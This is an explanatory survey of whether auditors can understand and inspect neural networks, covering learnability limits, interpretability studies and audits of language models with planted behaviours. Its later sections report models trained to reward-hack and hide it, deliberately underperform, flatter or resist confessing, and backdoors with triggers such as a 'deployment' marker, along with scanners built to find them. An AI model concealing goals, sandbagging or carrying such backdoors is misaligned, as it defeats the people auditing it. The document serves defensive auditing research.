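accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ) · (1/m + C)^(1/4)

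where m is the number of examples per step, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and J is the total size of the gradient steps when the network trains on random labels. C is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn from the class, which for parities is 2⁻ⁿ. With a million examples per step, the last factor is still about 1/32. With one example per step it is about 1, and the bound excludes nothing.

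Training on one example at a time is an exception, because a single gradient can reveal the example behind it. Abbe and Sandon's earlier *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) discusses a 2017 proof that the gradient of the loss is nearly the same whichever parity a network has to learn. That proof does not rule out learning parities from gradients, since the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Abbe and Sandon only conjecture that ordinary training on single examples from random starting weights fails to learn parities.

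Pseudorandom functions are even harder to learn. Any efficient method that could learn one from examples without its key would break it, so gradient descent must fail too. Training is therefore very unlikely to arrive at a particular cipher and its secret key just by fitting the cipher's outputs.

This is good evidence that training will not produce the constructions in the backdoor proofs by chance. However, learning theory limits only which functions training can reach, so the weights that compute a learnable function could still be hard to read. An obfuscated program, for example, may compute a function that is very easy to learn. Conversely, a parity is hard to learn but easy to describe, since a list of the input positions it depends on is a complete description.

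### A starting point that removes the limit

Conversely, Abbe and Sandon prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then some polynomial-size network with specially built starting weights can learn the class almost as accurately through gradient descent on one example at a time. Building these weights takes polynomial time and doesn't require knowing which function in the class the network will learn. In effect, the weights contain a computer that runs the learning algorithm, and the gradient steps write to its memory. The method tolerates a small amount of noise.

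A network of this kind cannot learn pseudorandom functions, because no efficient algorithm can, but it can learn parities of any length. So any argument that ordinary training is too crude to produce intricate computation cannot rest on gradient descent alone. It has to rest on how developers initialize the network and how many examples they average each gradient over.

Developers normally start from random weights, and the proof gives no reason to think training would build Abbe and Sandon's computer from there. The answer is less clear for later stages of training. Fine-tuning starts from a model that can already carry out many algorithms, so a conjecture about random starting weights does not apply to it. The theorem about noisy averages does apply, but only when batches are very large.

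### Hard problems inside honest networks

A network can also contain a computationally hard problem that training did not affect. For example, the untampered networks in the 2026 theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues have a frozen random first layer, and they contain colliding pairs that no efficient method can find if the lattice assumption holds.

Counting shows that the pairs exist. Suppose the first layer compresses 10,000 bits into 100 numbers, each between about −4,000 and 4,000. Dividing the space of possible results into cells 10⁻²⁴ wide gives about 10²⁷⁹⁰ cells. There are about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible inputs, so some of them must produce results in the same cell.

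This proves that an honestly trained network can have properties that no efficient auditor can work out. However, the hardness comes from the random numbers, and gradient descent only preserves it. The auditor also knows in advance that the pairs exist, and an attacker without a key cannot find them either. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that other kinds of compressing matrix would give the same result, but their proof does not cover a trained first layer.

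There is reason to think that ordinary training rarely produces computation that resists reading. Nearly all cryptography uses exact arithmetic in rigid algebraic structures, and small changes can destroy its security. Neural networks and other models that learn from noisy data do not easily express that kind of arithmetic. Random compression is unusual because it is both useful for learning and cryptographically hard.

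ARC finds it plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" like the circuits in the theorem on run-time detection, though less precisely. It also notes that most trained networks remain opaque to researchers. But that opacity may only reflect the limits of current methods, just as Egyptian hieroglyphs were unreadable for centuries even though nobody had encrypted them.

### Tiny networks that resist explanation

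If ordinary training leaves readable structure, it should be easiest to find in very small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each.

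ARC treats an explanation of such a network as a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. It judges the estimate by comparing its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. It also uses surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much of a coincidence the network's accuracy still seems. This measure adds the surprise in the facts that the explanation had to check to any surprise that remains afterwards. ARC considers the network fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it.

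| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Estimate compared with sampling | Full understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but 1 in 13,000 | Much more efficient | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate | No |

The smallest network divides the possible inputs into a few wedge-shaped regions, and its output is linear in each. ARC checked each region and found errors only in a thin sliver where the two numbers are almost equal. Calculating the sliver's size took a handful of operations, while estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons in four of the regions, and 22 for two near-equalities that each hold to about one part in 2,000. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about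 that much optimisation.

Checking every region soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. In the 432-parameter network, it identified what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons compute. One of these approximately tracks the largest number up to the previous step. Most of the other 11 have dense connections. ARC used what it had learned to design by hand a larger network that is 99 per cent accurate, but it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to produce an estimate for the trained network that competed with sampling.

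AlgZoo shows that ordinary training can produce computation that is difficult to explain completely, even in networks far too small for secure cryptography. It is weak evidence of computational hardness, because no asymptotic theorem applies to a single network with 432 weights, and ARC itself says that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models. ARC's standard is also demanding, since someone could know roughly what every neuron does and still not meet it because they couldn't calculate how often the network is right.

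### Sparse networks that people can read

Researchers have made more progress with language models by trying to explain less, usually one behaviour on one kind of prompt. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest subcircuit that could do each task well. These subcircuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models of similar ability.

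Gao and colleagues chose three subcircuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, spending about a day on each. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. A second subcircuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than the small size of a subcircuit, because the prediction could easily have been wrong.

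Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also say that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Their results show that training can produce readable computation when developers use far more compute, but not that ordinary training does so.

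*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly replicated the difference in size but found that, even in sparse models, the search can produce convincing subcircuits that do not reflect what the full model does. Drori searched for a subcircuit that performed a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes.

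In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences about a man and a woman, so a subcircuit could also succeed by picking the opposite of the second person's gender. That shortcut always fails when both people have the same gender, but the full model gets 81 per cent of those sentences right, so it must be doing something else. The search still often returned the shortcut. Drori attributes this to the search method, not to sparse training, and notes that switching off neurons the way Gao and colleagues did might have given more faithful results.

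Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights without choosing tasks. For each weight they sampled, a language model wrote a short rule describing where in a text the weight matters. A rule passed if, on text the language model had not seen, the places it described accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect and all other places for at most a quarter. On the strictest version of this test, 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense ones. The low figures for dense models may mean only that single weights are the wrong unit to read, because dense models tend to spread each concept over many weights.

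### Tracing computation in dense models

To find better units of analysis, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, *Circuit Tracing*) replaced part of a dense model with a substitute made of up to millions of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts. With the best substitute, an 18-layer research model predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident.

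To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute's errors, hold the attention patterns fixed, and draw a graph of how the active features affect one another and the output. For the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, the graph showed how features for the individual words combined to produce the acronym. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by a fifth. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. When the researchers altered features in the original model, the effects broadly matched the graphs, with some deviations. The graphs do not explain why attention moves information between places in the text.

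The researchers also trained substitutes for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. According to *Circuit Tracing*, an unofficial summary by Knowledge Atlas, the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. That is impressive for a model of that size, but an auditor cannot assume that the most worrying behaviour will appear on those prompts.

Two papers at ICML 2026 bear on how far to trust the method. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* takes the kind of substitute that Anthropic used and tests it on a toy model whose workings are known. The substitute could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts, which gives the right outputs but misrepresents how the model computes them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, is more encouraging. It reports that a language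 model's own neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features from sparse autoencoders, and it traces computations through the neurons directly. If this holds widely, dense training leaves more readable structure than many researchers had assumed, and auditors may not need a substitute.

### What would settle the question

To prove that the networks honest training typically produces resist reading, researchers would have to show that any efficient method for explaining them would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The result about colliding inputs comes closest, but it concerns a coincidence between two arbitrary inputs. A proof about a behaviour that an auditor might care about would be much stronger evidence, and so would a proof for networks with a learned first layer.

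A method whose compute needs grow no faster than those of training could provide evidence for the opposite view, and would bear out the riskier of the two bets that Christiano describes in *Returning to ARC*. Researchers could begin to test that bet on AlgZoo, where ARC has challenged them to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as efficiently as sampling does. ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered copies to guard against lucky guesses.

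Success on that one network would prove little. A single method that worked on the whole collection, and then on much larger networks, would be strong evidence that trained networks have explanations that are feasible to find. For language models, the explanations would also have to predict behaviour on prompts not used to find them, which many of Drori's subcircuits failed to do. If the work needed to explain a network kept growing exponentially with its size despite serious effort, that would be some evidence that trained networks resist reading, though someone might still find a better method.

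## How exact an audit must be, and what audits of real models have found

An auditor may not need a complete explanation of a network, even if ordinary training produces networks that are hard to explain fully. Most theorems about explanation queries concern exact answers, such as the smallest subcircuit or a guarantee for every input, though some also rule out close approximations. How much these theorems limit auditing depends on which audit questions need such answers.

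How exact an audit must be depends on its purpose. A bank that wants grounds to reject a loan network it bought needs only one refused application that a trivial change turns into an approval. It doesn't matter who caused the fault, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on both versions of the application. A developer who wants to repair the fault needs to find neurons that can be changed to remove it, and a list of 20 when 12 would do only makes the repair clumsier. A regulator who wants to know that no application can exploit the network needs much more, because a method that is right about 99.99 per cent of applications could still miss every one that exploits it.

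Lower standards of exactness don't help against the cryptographic backdoors, which defeat approximate tests as well.

### Subcircuits with guarantees

An auditor who does need a guarantee can sometimes get one from the tools that verify neural networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the verifier α,β-CROWN to find subcircuits that provably match the whole network throughout a region of inputs. They join the network to a copy in which only the candidate subcircuit is active, and feed both the same input z. The verifier then has to prove that

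|subcircuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ

for every z in the region, where δ is a chosen tolerance. The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time, and a removal stands only if the verifier can prove that the bound still holds.

These tests set the components outside the subcircuit to zero. Critics point out that the network may never produce such values itself. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer a second guarantee, which holds for any values the outside components would have on some input in a region.

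The third kind of guarantee concerns size and comes in four strengths. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a network that has two input bits and six components. Its output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. Component v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ are both 1 exactly when the inputs differ, and v₆ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network returns x₂.

| Guarantee | Meaning | Example |
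|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the subcircuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller subcircuit works | v₁ |

Removing components one at a time can get stuck at the second level, as in the example of v₁, v₂ and v₃. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass reaches the third level if adding components never breaks a working subcircuit. Their first two guarantees together ensure that property when the region for the outside components includes the region for the inputs, and when any mixture of values from different inputs could also arise from a single input. The last condition is strong, because neurons in a real network depend on one another. The result doesn't conflict with the hardness theorems,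 because each step calls a verifier that solves an NP-hard problem.

To approach the fourth level, they look for small groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. Under the same condition, every working subcircuit must include at least one component from each group. The smallest number of components that can include one from every group is therefore a lower bound on the size of any working subcircuit. In some tests on a network that reads handwritten digits, the simple search found a subcircuit whose size equaled this bound, which proves that no smaller one exists.

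The main experiments compared verified subcircuits with those found by the usual heuristic, which checks only a few sample inputs. Each search used three images (all from the same class, for the classifiers) and a region of slight pixel changes around them. The fourth column gives the share of heuristic subcircuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. The share for verified subcircuits is 100 per cent by construction.

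| Task | Components | Average size, heuristic and verified | Heuristic subcircuits that held | Time for a verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.8 and 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 and 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 and 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 and 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

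The heuristic took less than half a second in every case. How often it fails depends partly on how strict the test is. For the digits, the figure rises from 19 to 73 per cent if a subcircuit has to preserve only half of the winning answer's lead over the runner-up.

The guarantee takes time to compute, and it can also require a subcircuit too large to explain much. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel of the digits change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the verified subcircuits grew to an average of 29 of the 31 neurons. The digit network has only about 10,000 parameters, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle the most capable models.

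### When there is no single right explanation

Some obstacles to explanation would remain even with unlimited computing power. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every subcircuit, so computational hardness did not limit their search.

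Eighty-five subcircuits of the network computed the function perfectly. The neurons in each could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings. A second test started from two candidate algorithms, one computing "A or B, but not both" and the other "A without B, or B without A". Both fitted the network's internal signals perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they disagree about which intermediate steps the network computes or where it computes them.

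The median number of readings grew with the width of the hidden layers, from 38 at two neurons per layer to 910,000 at five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but no network in the width experiment had just one reading. Preferring the sparsest subcircuit didn't single out an explanation either. Méloux and colleagues note that large language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects multiple readings to disappear at scale should show why.

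An auditor who only wants to predict or change a model's outputs may not need a unique explanation, because several may serve equally well. Uniqueness matters more when the auditor wants to extend an explanation to untested inputs, because subcircuits that agree on the test data can disagree on other inputs.

Niels and Iván, two researchers in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, found problems with three standard tests of whether a subcircuit is faithful, complete and minimal. In one of their examples, a subcircuit with two useless components that cancel out passes all three tests, and so does the smaller subcircuit without them. If we treat the cancelling pair as one component, the larger subcircuit is no longer minimal. It would fail the stricter definitions of Hadad and colleagues outright, but in general the result can still depend on how the researcher divides the network into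 parts, however fast the algorithm is.

Information theory sets a different kind of limit. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that stands in for the model. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Rao proves that an explanation must differ from the model on at least one input if its complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant. This is because two functions that agree on every input are the same function, and so have the same complexity.

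The theorem holds however much computing power the auditor has, but it doesn't establish which inputs the explanation gets wrong, or how many. An explanation of a loan network is good enough for most purposes if it is wrong about only one application in a billion. But suppose a model has a backdoor whose only trigger is a random 300-bit string. A description of the model without the backdoor is about 300 bits shorter and is right on every input except the trigger. It does very well on any measure of average error, but it omits the backdoor, which is what the auditor wants to find. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) also points out that a simple argument from Kolmogorov complexity establishes no clear relation between an explanation's length and the size of its error.

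### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Several groups have tested auditing by giving a model a hidden behaviour and asking others to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of these experiments. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others trained a language model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its behaviour is scored) and then to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. In a separate experiment by Jordan Taylor and others, black-box access was not enough to identify models deliberately underperforming.

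Four teams are a small sample, and people cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate, based on Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways.

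The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the suspect model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. That tool uses a second AI model to write many pieces of raw text for the suspect model to continue, which can reveal things the suspect model has learned not to mention in conversation.

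That tool and the next two in the ranking need only black-box access. Tools that read or alter the model's internal signals did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse on average. One tool meant to make models more honest lowered overall success to 22 per cent, partly because the models began admitting to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

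The agent sometimes failed even when a tool had given it useful evidence. In one case, a sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue that the model was cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. On one model whose hidden behaviour was opposition to AI regulation, the same tool raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 attempts, while two black-box tools each raised them to 15.

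How developers had trained the models mattered as much as the choice of tool. Average success across tools ranged from 51 per cent on the easiest type of model to 22 per cent on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which type is most like the models auditors will face. They also expect better agents to make better use of the tools, so the percentages are a poor guide to what is possible in principle.

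### Searching language models for backdoors

Backdoors are a harder target than most of these behaviours, since an auditor may never see the behaviour without the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It exploits the tendency of backdoored language models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

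1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and samples its continuations with 510 different settings. Many of these turn out to be close copies of training examples, trigger included.
2. It collects the strings that recur most often.
3. It looks for strings that act on the model like a trigger. In backdoored models, the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger, and the output becomes both more predictable and very different from usual.
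4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase, and it succeeded on five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20 per cent. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner has no formal guarantees and that they tested mainly fixed triggers. An attacker who knew about the scanner could also train the backdoor to respond more narrowly. The scanner does not require prior knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, but its last step used different scoring rules for fixed phrases and insecure code.

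Hughes, Xing and colleagues got worse results with other methods in 2026, even though they assumed the defender knows what the attacker wants. They trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Two methods used the model's gradients to construct text that would make it drop its refusals. Both found plenty of such text but never the planted trigger. A third method measured how strongly each word or word fragment disturbed the weights responsible for refusals, and recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time.

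The triggers were hard to recover partly because planting a backdoor had left many models easy to manipulate in other ways, so the real trigger was one of many inputs with the same effect. Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is hard to recover the trigger consistently but easy to tell that something about the models is odd. Knowing that something is odd may be enough for an auditor deciding whether to accept a model.

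They also argue that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal cannot succeed, because ordinary models already contain countless things that work like backdoors. For example, an instruction to answer in Spanish switches the model's behaviour, and it differs from a backdoor only in that we judge it harmless. The scanner's results suggest that this claim is too strong, at least for backdoors that leave memorised examples in the model.

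An auditor can also get useful leads without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of its method on a model that misbehaves when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None set off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw them would know where to look.

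### What planted behaviours can show

Researchers planted all these behaviours by ordinary fine-tuning, so finding them does not contradict any theorem. The scanner works because the models memorised their poisoned examples, but the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues involves no such examples, and its triggers are not a fixed string. Ordinary fine-tuning also tends to change a small, readable part of a model's internal signals, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy models with such crude backdoors.

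Failures are just as hard to interpret, because a weak tool and a hard problem can produce the same result. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes models that switch language when the input contains a trigger. Even with the trigger present, probes for the language of the text classified it as English through most of the later layers. The trigger's signal was present throughout, but in a direction the probes did not measure. An auditor who relied on those probes would have found nothing, for reasons unrelated to computational complexity.

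*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that in similar models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, sparse autoencoder features separate prompts that contain the trigger from those that don't almost perfectly. The researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, which an auditor cannot do. Even then, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour.

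### Finding a fault and certifying that there is none

An auditor can search for faults with a heuristic that is usually wrong, as long as they can confirm any fault it finds by running the model. For the same reason, a misleading or incomplete explanation from an interpretability method is still useful if it leads the auditor to a prompt on which the model misbehaves.

Audits can also support claims about how often something happens, within limits. If an auditor runs a model on 10,000 typical inputs and sees no failure, the failure rate on inputs of that kind is probably below 3 in 10,000. A clean result from a scanner gives similar evidence. Suppose 1 per cent of the models in a public collection have a fixed-phrase backdoor like those Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. Since their scanner missed 5 of 41, a clean scan would lower the chance that a given model has such a backdoor from 1 per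 cent to about 0.12 per cent. It would give almost no evidence about other kinds of backdoor, which an attacker could use instead.

An approximate method cannot prove that a network has no fault, because the one input it misses may trigger the fault. A verifier can prove that no fault exists for small networks and narrow input regions, but no efficient method can do so for every network unless P equals NP.

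Better experiments could settle part of the disagreement. In the most useful design, some models would be clean and others would have planted behaviours, and the people who planted them would know the auditors' tools and use every method they could to hide the behaviours. Hughes and colleagues have taken a step in this direction by training some models to have the same internal signals on poisoned examples as clean models do. Repeating the experiment on larger and larger models would show whether the work of finding a behaviour grows roughly in proportion to model size or much faster. For behaviours that nobody planted, auditors could record their predictions before a model's release and compare them with the faults users later report.

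A long run of successful searches would be good evidence that auditors can find most of what matters, but a certificate would require a method that bounds a language model's behaviour on every permitted input. By contrast, the guarantees of Hadad and colleagues cover at most 72 components and slight changes to a few pictures at a time.
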